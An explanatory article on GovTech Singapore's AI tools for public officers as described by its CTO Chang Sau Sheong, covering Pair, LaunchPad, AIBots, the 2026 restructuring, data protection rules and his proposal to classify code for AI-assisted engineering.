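# Chang Sau Sheong on GovTech Singapore's AI tools for public officers

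## Who is Chang Sau Sheong, and which tools does he speak about?

Chang Sau Sheong is Chief Technology Officer and a Deputy Chief Executive of the Government Technology Agency of Singapore, or GovTech, which builds and runs digital systems for other government agencies. Since 2023, GovTech has given Singapore's roughly 150,000 public officers a growing set of tools that run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write text or code on request. The main tools are Pair, a chat assistant; LaunchPad, where officers propose ideas and try out different models; and AIBots, which they use to build chatbots that answer from officers' own documents. Chang talks about this work at conferences and in interviews as the executive responsible for products and technology, and does not claim to have invented the tools.

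### From the National Computer Board back to GovTech

Chang's first government job was at the National Computer Board, the agency Singapore set up in 1981 to computerise its civil service. In *My Tech Adventures in the Public Sector*, Chang (2024) recalls joining in the late 1990s and staying a couple of years before leaving to found his first start-up in the dotcom boom. He then spent more than ten years in start-ups. He also led product engineering teams at PayPal, Yahoo and HP, according to the biography in Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker*. He next worked for more than six years at SP Group, the electricity and gas utility, where he headed the group's information technology and ran its digital business, SP Digital. In an interview for Global Government Forum's *Why a tech industry veteran joined the civil service* (2024), he said he is proudest of that job.

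After SP Group he spent eight months at Temasek, the Singapore investment company, and moved to GovTech in February 2023. iTnews Asia's *GovTech gets new Deputy Chief Executive* quotes his LinkedIn post, in which he wrote, "I'm back." Besides the 1990s job, he had already spent part of 2017 as a Smart Nation Fellow, advising the team behind a service that monitors how well government websites perform. Yet a year into the new post he described himself as new to the civil service, after close to 28 years in technology companies.

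He still programs, so he knows first-hand the work that AI coding tools do. He has written five programming books, keeps a technical blog, and worked on three projects at once at a government hackathon in January 2024. He also co-founded a Java users' group in the 1990s and a Ruby one in the 2000s, and has organised the regional conference for the Go language since the 2010s (GovInsider, *Biennial STACK Developer Conference to spotlight developer productivity*, 2024).

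In early 2025 Chang told the interviewer Rutkowska, in *Inside Singapore's digital transformation*, that GovTech first wanted him because of worries about old systems, some of them on decades-old mainframes, and that AI became a big focus later. One of his first changes was to separate building products from building technical skill. He set up a Government Digital Products unit, which makes products that many agencies share, and a Government Technology Office, which looks after disciplines such as software engineering, design, data and AI. Both units still appear in his title in GovTech's *Our team* (2026).

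### GovTech and Open Government Products

GovTech took its present name and form in 2016, though Chang traces its history back to the National Computer Board. Some of its staff sit inside other agencies and manage their IT, largely by hiring vendors. Others are engineers who build digital services themselves. GovTech added this second approach later, and Chang wants more of it because government lost skills while vendors did the work. The agency is still changing. At its tenth-anniversary dinner in November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that it must keep renewing its capabilities and would continue to support retrenched officers, as reported in CNA's *GovTech must keep renewing capabilities, will continue to support retrenched officers* (2026).

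Open Government Products (OGP), which made Pair, belongs to GovTech but has a good deal of independence. Janil Puthucheary, then the minister in charge of GovTech, called it "one of our GovTech teams" in *STACKx Data & AI 2023 (Opening Remarks)* (Puthucheary, 2023). *More Public Officers Using AI Chatbot to Enhance Productivity*, a Straits Times report, describes it as an independent division of the agency (Abdullah, 2025). Both descriptions are accurate, so people can fairly call Pair a GovTech product even though it did not come out of either of the units that Chang set up.

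The dates also support this. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Puthucheary says OGP started work on Pair about a month later. The project was therefore already under way when Chang arrived in February.

### Pair

Officers use Pair Chat on their government devices much as anyone else uses ChatGPT, typing requests to draft an email, summarise a report or find a mistake in code. A commercial LLM writes the reply. In 2023 the model came from OpenAI through Microsoft's Azure cloud, under security arrangements that let officers enter fairly sensitive material. The service is free for officers. Puthucheary described it as a sparring partner for ideas, and as more advanced than the talking paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office.

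Open Government Products' *Pair* gives two reasons for not just using ChatGPT. Government information has to stay secure, and an assistant needs some knowledge of the government's context to give accurate or relevant help.

Several of Pair's features go beyond plain chat. Custom assistants are versions of the chatbot that an officer sets up for one recurring job. GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* (2025) explains that officers can share an assistant with colleagues, which saves them from building the same thing again. Singapore General Hospital made one to help doctors with its guidelines on giving antibiotics around surgery. Batch Jobs apply an analysis to thousands of inputs at once, so officers don't have to paste in each text separately. The National Heart Centre has used it on clinical notes and other medical text. Pair also has templates for common government documents. The hospital examples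 are success stories from Open Government Products' *Empowering Singapore's public officers with AI*, so they are good evidence of how people use Pair but weak evidence of how well it works.

Pair Intern is for government computers that have no internet connection, for security reasons, and so cannot run Pair Chat. These computers do have email, so an officer can write to Pair Intern as if to a colleague and receive the LLM's answer as a reply. Open Government Products' *OGP Products* presents it as the way to bring LLMs to these devices.

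OGP also uses the Pair name for two other products. Pair Search searches parliamentary debates, legislation and court judgments. Pair Noms turns an audio recording of a meeting into minutes in the government's house style.

### LaunchPad

Pair is for getting today's work done. LaunchPad is for working out what else AI could do, and whether somebody has built it already.

LaunchPad opened in April 2023, when Chang had been at GovTech for about two months. The agency's data science and AI division, then under Jason See, created it. In Microsoft's *GovTech’s LaunchPad ignites AI innovation across Singapore’s Public Sector*, See explains that his team wanted a single place to gather ideas from officers and show them products and prototypes they could use. Microsoft supplies the Azure OpenAI service that LaunchPad uses. See has since moved to the Ministry of Education as its chief information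 officer.

The platform has areas for ideas, discovery and learning. In the ideas area, an officer posts a problem or a proposal, and other officers comment and vote. An agency can also run its own "ideathon", a brainstorming exercise around a chosen challenge, and can keep it private. The discovery area is a catalogue of AI uses, prototypes and finished products from across government. The learning area holds guides, including a playbook on how to write prompts, the instructions a user gives an LLM.

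LaunchPad has a "magic wand" button for the many officers who notice a problem long before they can state it clearly. The button was still in beta testing when *Generating Momentum for AI Adoption in the Public Service* (2025), published in the Civil Service College's journal ETHOS, described it. The officer types in a problem, and an LLM rewrites it as a question beginning "How might we", a formula designers use to turn a complaint into something people can work on. In an invented example, "residents keep phoning us about parking permits" might become "How might we help residents sort out a parking permit without a phone call?" The officer sees both versions side by side. The votes then give GovTech a rough idea of which problems many agencies share.

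Officers can also use LaunchPad to try out several LLMs. GovTech's *LaunchPad* compares LaunchPad's tool with Pair Chat. At the time, Pair Chat ran on a ChatGPT-based model, while LaunchPad's tool used several models and gave users more control over each one's responses. An officer could therefore compare the models on a task before anyone decided to build on one of them.

GovTech takes some ideas further through its LAUNCH! programme. It first checks whether an existing product already does the job and, if so, directs the agency to it. It picks promising ideas from the rest for hackathons, held every two months, where its engineers and data scientists build a prototype with the officers who know the work. A successful prototype may become a feature of an existing product, or an outside company may help develop it. One idea that completed this process was Appraiser, a tool for drafting student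 testimonials, which began with a polytechnic lecturer's suggestion.

### AIBots

Teams at the hackathons often built the same thing. Chang told Rutkowska that out of 15 teams at an event, 12 might be working on ways to summarise documents. GovTech therefore built that function once, as AIBots, a central platform that every agency could share. According to ETHOS, an officer with no technical training can make a bot in as little as 15 minutes.

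The technique is retrieval-augmented generation, which means that the software looks things up first and writes afterwards. Products differ in the details, but the usual design works like this:

1. The officer uploads documents, say a leave policy and a set of standard procedures, and writes instructions on how the bot should behave.
2. The software cuts the documents into short passages. It stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
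3. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question into numbers in the same way and finds the passages that match it most closely.
4. It sends those passages to an LLM, along with the question and the officer's instructions.
5. The LLM writes an answer from what it has received.

None of this requires retraining the LLM. If the leave policy changes, the officer replaces the document. The weak point is the search. If it picks the wrong passage, the LLM will write a fluent answer based on that passage. An out-of-date document will also produce an out-of-date answer, and the LLM can misread even the right passage.

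AIBots and Pair overlap somewhat. The hospital's antibiotic assistant, which helps staff with written guidelines, seems well suited to AIBots, so an officer could reasonably wonder which product to use. The overlap may exist simply because the products come from different parts of GovTech.

### Other tools

Chang also speaks about software that drafts replies to citizens' questions, which an officer corrects before they go out. He did not name it to Rutkowska, but the description fits SmartCompose, which GovTech developed for the Housing & Development Board, the public housing agency. The board's staff had first asked for live translation at service counters and a better way to match buyers with sellers of resale flats, but GovTech's engineers thought those problems were too specific to single departments. They chose email instead because it was a burden on the whole board and many other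 agencies. SmartCompose drafts replies from a selected store of the board's own information and masks personal details.

Roy Choudhury reports in *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good* that Chang listed several more tools at a conference in October 2024. They included Kaki, a chatbot residents use to report municipal problems, and GovText and Maestro, two platforms agencies use to build their own AI models.

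People other than Chang have presented the newest products. GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, presented AI Assistant Desk, a suite meant to give every public officer a secure digital assistant, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). The suite includes a register of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps and can act on other systems. The register lets GovTech see who owns each agent and what it is doing.

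### What Chang has said, and when

Chang's LinkedIn posts about joining GovTech concern the change of job. On the AI tools, the record consists mostly of talks and interviews, and for several of the talks it comes down to a reporter's summary or an entry in a conference programme. The main items are these:

- **April 2024:** interview with Global Government Forum, mostly about his career. He mentions none of the three main tools.
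- **September 2024:** essay for Public Sector Network, in his own words, on GovTech's history and its dependence on vendors. The three tools are absent here too.
- **October 2024:** keynote at Public Sector Day, an event that Amazon Web Services organised with the news site GovInsider. He spoke about Pair and AIBots and gave user figures for both.
- **November 2024:** talk on AI coding assistants at STACK, GovTech's developer conference. The abstract in GovTech's *STACK 2024 Developer Conference* (2024) promises a survey from code completion to chatbots, and an account of GovTech's efforts to spread them through the public sector.
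- **Early 2025:** interview with Rutkowska for Apolitical, in which he explains where AIBots came from.
- **May 2026:** talk at GovTech's Industry Engagement event. He argued that government must now label its software code by sensitivity, as it already does with data, and worried aloud about officers without engineering training who build their own software. The report is GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* (2026).
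- **November 2026:** plenary talk at the STACK Conference. GovTech's *STACK Conference 2026* (2026) lists him directly after Tan Kiat How, the Senior Minister of State who opened the second day on 5 November, with no abstract.

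## Why does he want government to build its own tools?

Chang has two arguments for building technology inside government. His argument about outsourcing is that agencies have old systems they can no longer change themselves, so government needs its own engineers. His argument for central platforms is that agencies keep inventing the same tool, so GovTech should build it once for all of them. AIBots comes out of the platform argument. The outsourcing argument is mostly about systems without AI, so it supports the AI tools less directly than it may seem to.

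### What outsourcing cost

Chang told Rutkowska that Singapore's government handed much of its technology work to vendors from the 1990s to the early 2010s and lost skill as a result. In the 2024 essay, he explains that government IT teams inside agencies managed vendor engagements, many of which lasted for decades. A public tender might bring in a new vendor when the technology needed replacing, but the new vendor worked the same way as the old one. Because government staff supervised the work rather than doing it, they lost the ability to do it themselves.

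Chang inherited this argument. In April 2018, Chan Cheow Hoe, then the Government Chief Digital Technology Officer, was already presenting in-house engineers as the alternative to outsourcing everything, according to GovTech's *8 insights from Singapore’s Government Chief Digital Techology Officer*. In GovInsider's *Singapore’s Permanent Revolution*, an official named Chan, evidently the same man, said more bluntly, "We were just a buyer," and complained that project managers had become contract managers.

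Relying on vendors can become expensive as systems age. Even some of the systems that the government has modernised are now 10 to 20 years old. An agency that needs a change has to go back to the vendor because its own staff lack the engineering knowledge, and Chang said the price can be "sky-high". Some of the machines are also becoming obsolete. In an April 2024 interview with Global Government Forum, he said this was the subject he most wanted to raise with other governments.

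He estimates that the government has thousands of ageing systems, based on hundreds of agencies with dozens of systems each, though not all of them need replacing. The estimate is rough, but the order of magnitude is believable. The Star reports that GovTech wants to run automated security tests on some 2,000 systems that hold citizens' data and transactions. By July 2026 GovTech was modernising more than 50 systems, so most of the work probably remains to be done.

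Chang then argues that government now operates through its digital services, which makes the loss of skill "unacceptable". An agency that can't change its software will struggle to change the service. He writes that there will never be enough GovTech engineers for government to do everything itself, so vendors should develop critical systems jointly with government. The essay does not settle who would own the code, or how much of it government engineers would have to write before they could run the system without the vendor.

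This argument is persuasive for critical systems, but it applies only partly to a chat assistant. An agency that subscribes to a commercial chatbot has not given up a skill it once had, and it can change supplier far more easily than it can replace a 20-year-old benefits system. It may still come to depend on the supplier's prices and product decisions, but that problem is milder, and government could handle some of it with a well-written contract. Security is a separate reason for government to build its own tools.

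### Products in one unit, skills in another

Chang's two new units divide the work of rebuilding. Government Digital Products makes shared products and provides the infrastructure on which agencies can build their own. The Government Technology Office resembles a company's chief technology office. It tries to keep its specialists' skills level with those in the commercial world, and is responsible for making sure that agencies know enough to use AI well.

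The split follows from the shortage of engineers. GovTech can't build everything for everyone, so it has to choose the products that serve the most agencies and help agencies manage the rest. Chang told Rutkowska that after a hackathon, GovTech lends engineers to develop an officer's idea into a pilot, then hands the project back at a certain stage. The agency can then continue with its own people or hire a vendor, even for a new AI project, and GovTech supports the transition.

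### Twelve teams with the same idea

Chang bases his case for central platforms on hackathons where, he says, 12 out of 15 teams (an illustrative figure) would often be working on document summaries. If all 12 prototypes had gone into service, government would have had to host and secure 12 summarisers, and 12 teams would have had to adapt their software whenever a model supplier withdrew a version. In ten years, some of the summarisers would have joined the ageing systems that nobody in the agency could maintain. AIBots provided one product instead, and the teams could move on to less common problems.

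Chang makes the general case in his ETHOS article *Solving Real World Problems in the Public Service with AI* (2025). From 2023, GovTech staff posted to 13 agencies helped run 21 AI experiments, one of which went into use across government. The experiments looked different to the agencies but repeatedly needed the same parts: an LLM, a way to search documents, protection for personal data, and connections to existing databases. For example, an aid for writing social workers' reports and a tool for answering the public's emails both had to remove personal details, so it makes sense to build that part once.

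His other example is the platform that drafts replies to citizens, which is probably SmartCompose. Chang said GovTech had piloted it with a few agencies and then put it into full production in several systems. Singapore's Syariah Court and Registry of Muslim Marriages had a backlog of more than 10,000 queries when GovTech built them a trial system that wrote first drafts of replies.

According to ETHOS, officers in 90 agencies had used SmartCompose to generate 12,850 emails, and the average time to draft a reply had fallen from 20 minutes to 5.4. If these figures are accurate, the tool had saved about 3,100 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. The average was only about 143 emails per agency, so many of the agencies had probably done little more than try it. Chang does not explain how GovTech measured the drafting times. The figures show, as he argues, that one product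 can reach many agencies, but the time saved was still small at that date.

Under a policy that Chang calls "thousand flowers bloom", GovTech encourages every agency to experiment, which is how 12 teams end up with the same idea. Duplication at a hackathon takes only a few days of work, and GovTech learns from it which needs are common. Duplicate finished systems cost money every year, so the policy tolerates duplication in experiments to avoid it in finished systems. This works only if GovTech notices the duplication early and agencies then give up their own versions.

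Officers also use the central products to experiment. According to GovInsider's *The invisible scaffolding behind public sector tech*, nurses at KK Women's and Children's Hospital did not wait for the hospital's IT department and used Pair to build a chatbot that looks up protocols and calculates doses.

### What GovTech builds and what it buys

When Chang talks about government building AI tools, he usually means the software around the LLM. GovTech builds the interface officers use, the login system that controls access, the rules on what the tool may do, and the connections to government documents and systems. Outside companies supply the LLMs.

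There are exceptions where local knowledge matters. GovTech trained LionGuard, a small model that detects hateful or harmful text, because commercial filters worked poorly on Singlish, the local form of English. Chang says in ETHOS that LionGuard outperformed those filters on text containing Singlish. GovTech also helped adapt a model that detects scam websites by training it further on local examples. He reports that the adapted model flagged nine times as many scam sites as a version trained only on global data.

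Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, offer a way to test whether this division is sensible. Some of them helped to build SEA-LION, Singapore's publicly funded family of models for South-East Asian languages, so they know the costs of building and have some stake in it. They write that a government can buy access to a model, build one, or combine the two, for instance by using a purchased model to answer questions from the government's own documents. AIBots takes the combined route. The paper uses a case from Chang's article as its example, in which SkillsFuture Singapore, the national skills agency, analyses about 30,000 customer cases a quarter. It adds that the agency does this without leaking citizens' information to the model's supplier, a claim that is not in Chang's article.

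The paper assesses the routes on seven criteria but gives no scores, so the strengths in this table are an interpretation of its arguments as applied to tools such as Pair and AIBots.

| Criterion | Case for government's own model | What a layer around a bought model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Strong: the owner decides how the model treats politics and history, and can run it in a crisis | Makes it easier to change supplier, but gives little control over the model's values |
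| Privacy, safety and security | Moderate: allows deeper protection against some attacks | Controls access and keeps records; a privately hosted copy can keep data in an approved cloud |
| Cost | Weak unless use is heavy and sustained | Needs little money at the start |
| Economic and regional development | Strong: creates research jobs and local expertise | Gives local developers a base for specialised products |
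| Resources and sustainability | Weak: needs scarce experts, chips and electricity | Needs ordinary software engineers |
| National context | Strong for languages that commercial models handle badly | Can supply local laws and policies from documents |
| Changing costs and capabilities | Mixed: skill takes practice, so waiting has a price | Can adopt better models as they appear |

For an assistant that drafts emails in English, most of this favours the layer. The resources criterion counts especially against GovTech training a large model, because Chang himself assumes it will never have enough engineers. The legal part of national context also favours the layer. Lu and colleagues cite a legal chatbot that New York City developed for more than $600,000 and then shut down because its advice was unreliable, and they suggest that a dependable commercial model with controlled access to documents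 may be safer.

SEA-LION's history is further evidence. The team trained its first models from scratch, mainly to learn how, then switched to adapting models that other organisations had released. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model took about 76,000 hours of chip time, while Meta used about 6.4 million hours to train a model of that size from scratch.

The layer falls short on sovereignty. If foreign suppliers suspended their services, Pair would still have its interface and access rules but no model to generate answers. A government could prepare for this by keeping an adapted open model in reserve, and Singapore has the expertise to do so. Neither Chang's essay nor his ETHOS article deals with the possibility.

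### What changed in 2026

GovTech's *Industry Engagement (IE) 2026* describes a half-day event in May 2026 where Chang spoke to business leaders and industry partners. He told them that the speed of government's decisions had replaced its engineering capacity as the limit on what it could build. He asked vendors to send smaller teams and bring working prototypes.

This is a change from 2024, when he said government needed vendors because it was short of engineers. AI coding tools probably explain the change. If a few people can quickly produce a working prototype, building becomes cheaper relative to buying, and a vendor's large workforce matters less. But an agency loses most of that gain if it takes months to approve a project. CNA reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a related point in November, saying that policymakers and technologists need to work together much earlier.

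At the same event Chang presented PlatformAI, a common base that lists Copilot, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini beside the government's own products. Under this approach government has to build relatively little, because officers can use a commercial assistant directly while GovTech provides the shared base underneath it. Pair then has to compete with strong alternatives, although it was still widely used in June.

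GovTech takes a similar approach to AI agents with AI Assistant Desk, which it also calls Desk. Goh Wei Boon, GovTech's chief executive, told The Straits Times, in an interview republished by The Star, that Desk's security layer stays the same when GovTech adds or replaces an outside company's tool. For example, the layer could stop an agent from deleting files. Some officers were testing Desk in June, and GovTech planned a wider release later in the year. Goh does not mention PlatformAI in his reported remarks, so it is unclear whether Desk will run on PlatformAI, operate alongside it or replace part of it.

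Chang was due to speak again at the STACK Conference in November. GovTech's *Media* carries two ministers' opening addresses from the conference but no text of his talk, so the latest clear statement of his position is from the May event.

### The July restructuring

On 15 July 2026 GovTech announced that it was retrenching 93 staff, in the first of three phases over two years. In a letter to staff (GovTech, 2026), its chairman, Chng Kai Fong, explained that GovTech had to stop managing projects that vendors deliver and start owning and running products itself. A project ends when the vendor hands over what the contract specified, but a product such as Singpass, the national digital identity, needs a team that keeps securing and improving it for as long as people use it. GovTech therefore wants more engineers, designers and product managers, and fewer people who supervise vendors.

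This is very close to Chang's outsourcing argument, but the similarity does not show that he made the decision. Chng wrote that "the GovTech leadership team and I" had made the decisions. Chang is a member of GovTech's executive committee, but neither the letter nor the government's later reply in Parliament names him. The tone also differs. Chang wrote in 2024 that reorganising GovTech would take a great deal of patience. Chng considered relying on people to leave naturally over many years, but rejected it because each year of delay makes critical systems older.

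Chng also denied that AI was behind the cuts, saying that the shift had begun years before the current wave of AI. Chan Cheow Hoe's remarks from 2018 support him on the direction of the shift, but they can't show whether AI coding tools affected its timing. Chng's plan to hire more engineers is also hard to reconcile with Chang's statement two months earlier that engineering capacity was no longer the limit, unless Chang was referring to how fast software can be produced and Chng to the people needed to maintain it for years.

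CNA's *GovTech cuts 93 jobs in ‘first phase’ of transition* (2026) puts the expected total of job cuts at 7 to 9 per cent of the workforce, or about 300 people. Other accounts, including that of NTUC, the national trade union body, describe the same percentage as roles "affected". CNA's version makes more sense because the first phase alone affected 305 officers, already about 8 per cent of GovTech's 3,900 staff. Of these officers, 102 stayed or moved to other roles, 110 began retraining and 93 lost their jobs, according to the ministry's reply to Parliament on 4 August (MDDI, 2026).

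Members of Parliament asked whether the government could have avoided the 93 retrenchments. Kenneth Goh asked about spreading them over a longer period. Sharael Taha asked whether the ministry had foreseen the shift and arranged retraining in time. Andre Low asked how many of the 93 had received interviews or offers for vacant posts, and whether GovTech had to exhaust redeployment options before recruiting outsiders for similar work.

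Jasmin Lau, the senior minister of state who answered, said that the ministry had been consulted and supported the plan. She said GovTech had tried natural departures, targeted hiring and retraining for several years, but these had not changed the workforce enough. It had considered its own staff before outside recruits "where there was a suitable pathway". In response to the suspicion that older staff had suffered most, she said that people in their forties made up 42 per cent of those leaving and the same share of everyone affected. She gave no equivalent figure for those over 50.

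Her reply did not answer Low's first question, which was how many of the 93 had received an offer. MDDI says that GovTech and its partners had found more than 300 relevant job openings and that interested officers were applying or interviewing. GovTech expects to employ more people at the end of the two years than it does now, so the dispute is mainly about how many of its vendor managers could have learned the new jobs.

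## How are government data and AI-written code kept safe?

Before Pair, officers could use chatbots like ChatGPT at work only with public data, which ruled out the internal reports and draft letters that take up much of their day. OGP, GovTech and ministers, not Chang, have set out the rules that let Pair handle more than public data. Chang's own argument is about software code. He made it in 2026, when AI agents could already write code faster than anyone could read it.

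### One document's trip through Pair

According to Open Government Products, the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office approved Pair for data up to Restricted / Sensitive Normal. The label combines a security classification with a sensitivity level, and officers may not enter anything that exceeds either one.

Suppose an officer wants a summary of a report with that label, such as one on complaints about a grant scheme. The officer has to open Pair on a government device, which keeps the report off any home computer. Someone could still retype a paragraph into a public chatbot on a phone, although the government forbids officers to put sensitive information into unapproved AI systems, the digital ministry told Parliament in May (MDDI, 2026).

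Software may check the text before it is passed on. In *Regulations on Input Prompts for Large Language Models*, the minister, Teo (2024), told Parliament that the government screens for sensitive data and shows officers visual reminders about data security. She did not say how much sensitive data the screening misses.

The report then goes to a company's LLM, which has to process the text to summarise it, so the remaining protections cover what the company may do with the text afterwards. Open Government Products (OGP) at first promised that Pair logged no data on Azure. In 2024 the team moved Pair to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, according to its product log, and OGP has since widened the promise to cover logging by LLM providers in general. Teo said that the government's contracts include clauses against keeping its data and limits on using the data to train other products. Gerald Giam,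 one of the members who had asked, also asked which companies had signed non-disclosure agreements and how the government checked that they complied. Teo named no companies and did not describe the checks, so outsiders have to trust that the companies comply.

Even when all the data protections work, a summary can be wrong, for example by giving the number of complaints as 410 when the report has 140. The government relies on the officer to catch such errors. Puthucheary (2023), in *Implication if civil servants use ChatGPT*, told Parliament that civil servants remain directly responsible for making their documents accurate. Weng (2023), in *Public service will manage risks of using AI*, repeated the rule in a letter to a newspaper and disclosed that Pair had helped to improve the letter. The rule makes officers accountable and gives them a reason to check, but a busy officer can still miss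 an error. In late 2024 OGP built an evaluation suite, Pair Rome, to test the quality of Pair's answers, but its product log doesn't include any results.

If the officer had pasted in a paragraph from a more highly classified paper, only the screening and the officer's care could have stopped it. If both failed, the contract would limit the damage but not undo the breach. Teo described separate arrangements for such material. Agencies may adapt an open-source model for sensitive data but must run it on government servers and computers. They keep highly sensitive data off the internet.

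In July 2026 Fadli Fawzi, another member, asked what the government had since done to strengthen the rules. MDDI (2026) replied that the 2024 approach still applied and that it regularly reviewed the safeguards, but it did not name any new ones.

### Approval for risky bots

AIBots accepts documents up to the same classification level as Pair, and GovTech plans to support higher classifications. A bot needs more control than a private chat because many colleagues may rely on it. GovTech's *Getting Started* therefore requires approval from the AI Development Group for any bot that answers questions on high-risk subjects, which are health and safety, legal matters, critical infrastructure and security. A dose calculator like the one nurses built in Pair would need this approval if it were built in AIBots.

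Creators can share other bots with a selected group of testers straight away, but they must seek approval and submit test results before sharing any bot with a whole agency or the whole government.

So an officer could try out a bot on leave policy with a few colleagues the same afternoon, while a bot on fire safety would have to wait. The weak point is that the creator decides which kind of bot it is. GovTech makes creators responsible for seeking approval, and the AIBots team passes on only the details of each bot's creation. An officer who thinks of tenancy disputes as routine customer service might not realise that a bot about them deals with a legal matter. The check before full release would probably catch the mistake, but testers may already have acted on the bot's advice.

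### Why Chang wants to classify code

In May 2026 Chang argued that government must label its code as well as its data. "We cannot do this without proper code classification," GovInsider quoted him as saying. He explains his reasoning more fully in an undated essay, *From vibe coding to agentic engineering*. "Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI system, with little or no traditional programming.

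Chang organises the subject by five levels of AI engineering, which he credits to Dan Shapiro:

1. The AI suggests the next piece of code while a developer types.
2. An AI coding assistant, such as Claude Code or Cursor, carries out a task of several steps across many files.
3. An agent takes a job from the list of pending work and carries it through to deployment. People write the requirements and review the result.
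4. Several specialised agents design, write, test and deploy software together, and people coordinate them.
5. People describe the outcome they want, and agents build the whole system.

In May, Chang placed most Singapore agencies at level 2, where they were experimenting with assistants. In the essay, he describes agencies as still moving into level 2, and GovTech's own engineers as at level 2 and preparing for level 3. He writes that low-risk systems that are easy to rebuild could move to level 3 or 4, while critical national infrastructure should stay at level 2 under stronger controls.

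The higher levels make code review harder. When people wrote all the code, a colleague could read each change before it went live. An agent can write thousands of lines in minutes. At 300 lines an hour (an illustrative figure), a careful reviewer would need ten hours to read 3,000 lines. In GovTech's tests of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, heavy users of AI submitted twice as many changes as light users. That may be partly because the most productive engineers took to the tool first, but someone had to review the changes either way.

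A reviewer may approve code without understanding it. Chang admits he once let Claude Code change a codebase he had not touched for months, approved the result, and then realised he did not really know what had changed or why it worked.

Code classification determines which AI tools engineers may use on which code. Chang starts from the premise that code is usually less risky than the data it handles. For example, a system that pays benefits has a database of people's incomes, but the code that displays its application form contains no income data. If the code automatically takes the data's label, engineers can't use an outside AI tool on either, but if the code has its own label, they can use the tool on the form without giving it access to the income records. Other parts of the code, such as the rules for spotting fraud, might deserve a stricter label because they would help someone cheat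 the system.

So the policy loosens restrictions at least as much as it tightens them. In the essay, Chang presents code classification mainly as a way to let engineers use AI safely, although GovInsider's headline sounds like a call for more control.

Besides the label on the code, GovTech has to consider the tool, the model's location and the permissions together, because the same assistant can be more or less risky depending on its set-up. Chang contrasts a set-up in which Claude Code runs on a Singapore-based model and can only read with one in which Copilot runs on an overseas model and has broad access.

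Code classification predates May, since the programme for GovTech's Innovation Day in 2025 listed it as an initiative for using AI assistants on classified code. Chang writes that it is approved and in use within GovTech's teams, and GovTech's *Building better, faster* confirms that engineers' choice of tools depends partly on how sensitive the code is. Chang writes that unclear policy was still blocking its extension to code that other agencies own. He does not list the tiers or the tools that each one allows, so outsiders can't judge how strict the system is.

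### Instructions, a reviewer and proofs

Chang's team gives coding assistants a centrally managed package called the Agent Prime Directives. It contains reusable prompts, documentation for government platforms, and security controls from IM8, the government's internal IT rulebook, which is not fully published. With this package, an assistant can follow the government's rules from the start. Some GovTech engineers now write no code by hand, but an LLM can fail to follow instructions, so the code still has to be checked.

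Prelude, GovTech's AI code reviewer, comments on bugs, poor practice and security flaws in code written by people and AI. Engineers rated roughly half of its comments as a good catch or helpful. This is encouraging for an early tool, but the figure doesn't cover the flaws Prelude missed, which GovTech would also need to count to know how safe the code is. It is unclear whether Prelude checks compliance yet. GovInsider reports that it flags compliance problems, but Chang's essay lists compliance checks against IM8 as coming soon.

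GovTech has also revised IM8, which used to apply one set of controls to every system. In Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, explains that the new version matches the controls to each system's level of risk. A portal that GovTech launched in 2024 turns the written rules into a format that software can read, so agencies can check their systems every day. One of the checking tools, CodeSCAPE, scans code and guides agencies on compliance, according to GovTech. These tools fit Chang's view that a busy team will ignore any policy that exists only on paper. When AI produces the code, he wants the platform to apply the rules automatically.

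Chang hopes for formal verification of the most critical systems, which means proving mathematically that code does what its specification requires. An ordinary test of a benefits formula might confirm that 500 sample households receive no more than the legal maximum, while a proof would cover every possible household. However, if the specification contains the wrong maximum, code that has been proven to meet it can still pay the wrong amount. GovTech was still discussing with researchers how practical formal verification would be, so it does not yet protect any systems.

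Chang does not expect any one of these methods to replace human review. He wants the amount of review to depend on how much harm a failure would do and how hard the system would be to rebuild. People would still review high-risk national systems, but would spend less time on individual lines of code and more on whether the systems behave correctly.

### "A Pandora's box"

Officers without engineering training, called citizen developers, can now use AI to build working government software. Chang said in May that this "has opened up a Pandora's box" because such officers may not understand the technology they are handling.

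Chang's essay describes a product manager at GovTech who built an internal tool over a weekend. The tool used real data and solved a problem that his team had waited months to get an engineer for. Chang was excited, and then felt "a knot" in his stomach. Nobody had reviewed the tool's security, written tests for it or planned its maintenance, and only the product manager knew it existed.

Yet Chang wants officers to build more of these tools. In the process he describes, an officer makes a prototype, enters it in a catalogue called Backstage, and deploys it on the government's approved commercial cloud. Prelude scans the code. Engineers join only if the prototype proves useful enough for the government to fund it as a product.

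Chang's warning and his aim are compatible if officers use this process. The weekend tool was risky because its maker had bypassed the usual controls, and a catalogue can't protect a tool that nobody enters in it. Chang therefore wants to make the approved route the easiest one. That seems more promising than a ban, since he says officers already build software without permission. But he describes the route as if it were complete, when Prelude's automatic repairs, for example, were still to come.

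Chang worries about leaked data, insecure code and software with no clear owner. He also points out that nobody has settled who is liable when an AI agent introduces a security flaw. It could be the developer who approved the code, the organisation that deployed the tool, or the company that built the model.

### Knowing who owns an agent

The ownership problem gets worse with agents, which can act by themselves. An officer can correct a chatbot's draft before sending it, but an agent may send the email before the officer has checked it. MDDI (2025) told Parliament that the government was being careful with agents because their risks can have "cascading consequences".

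GovTech's planned register of agents would deal with part of this. In the interview that The Star republished, Goh said that AI Assistant Desk's rules could also stop agents from emailing people outside government, or limit the number of recipients. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* presents these limits as definite, but it relies on the same interview. If the weekend tool had been an agent, a register would have helped GovTech know whom to call, but a register can't show that the owner understands what the agent is doing.

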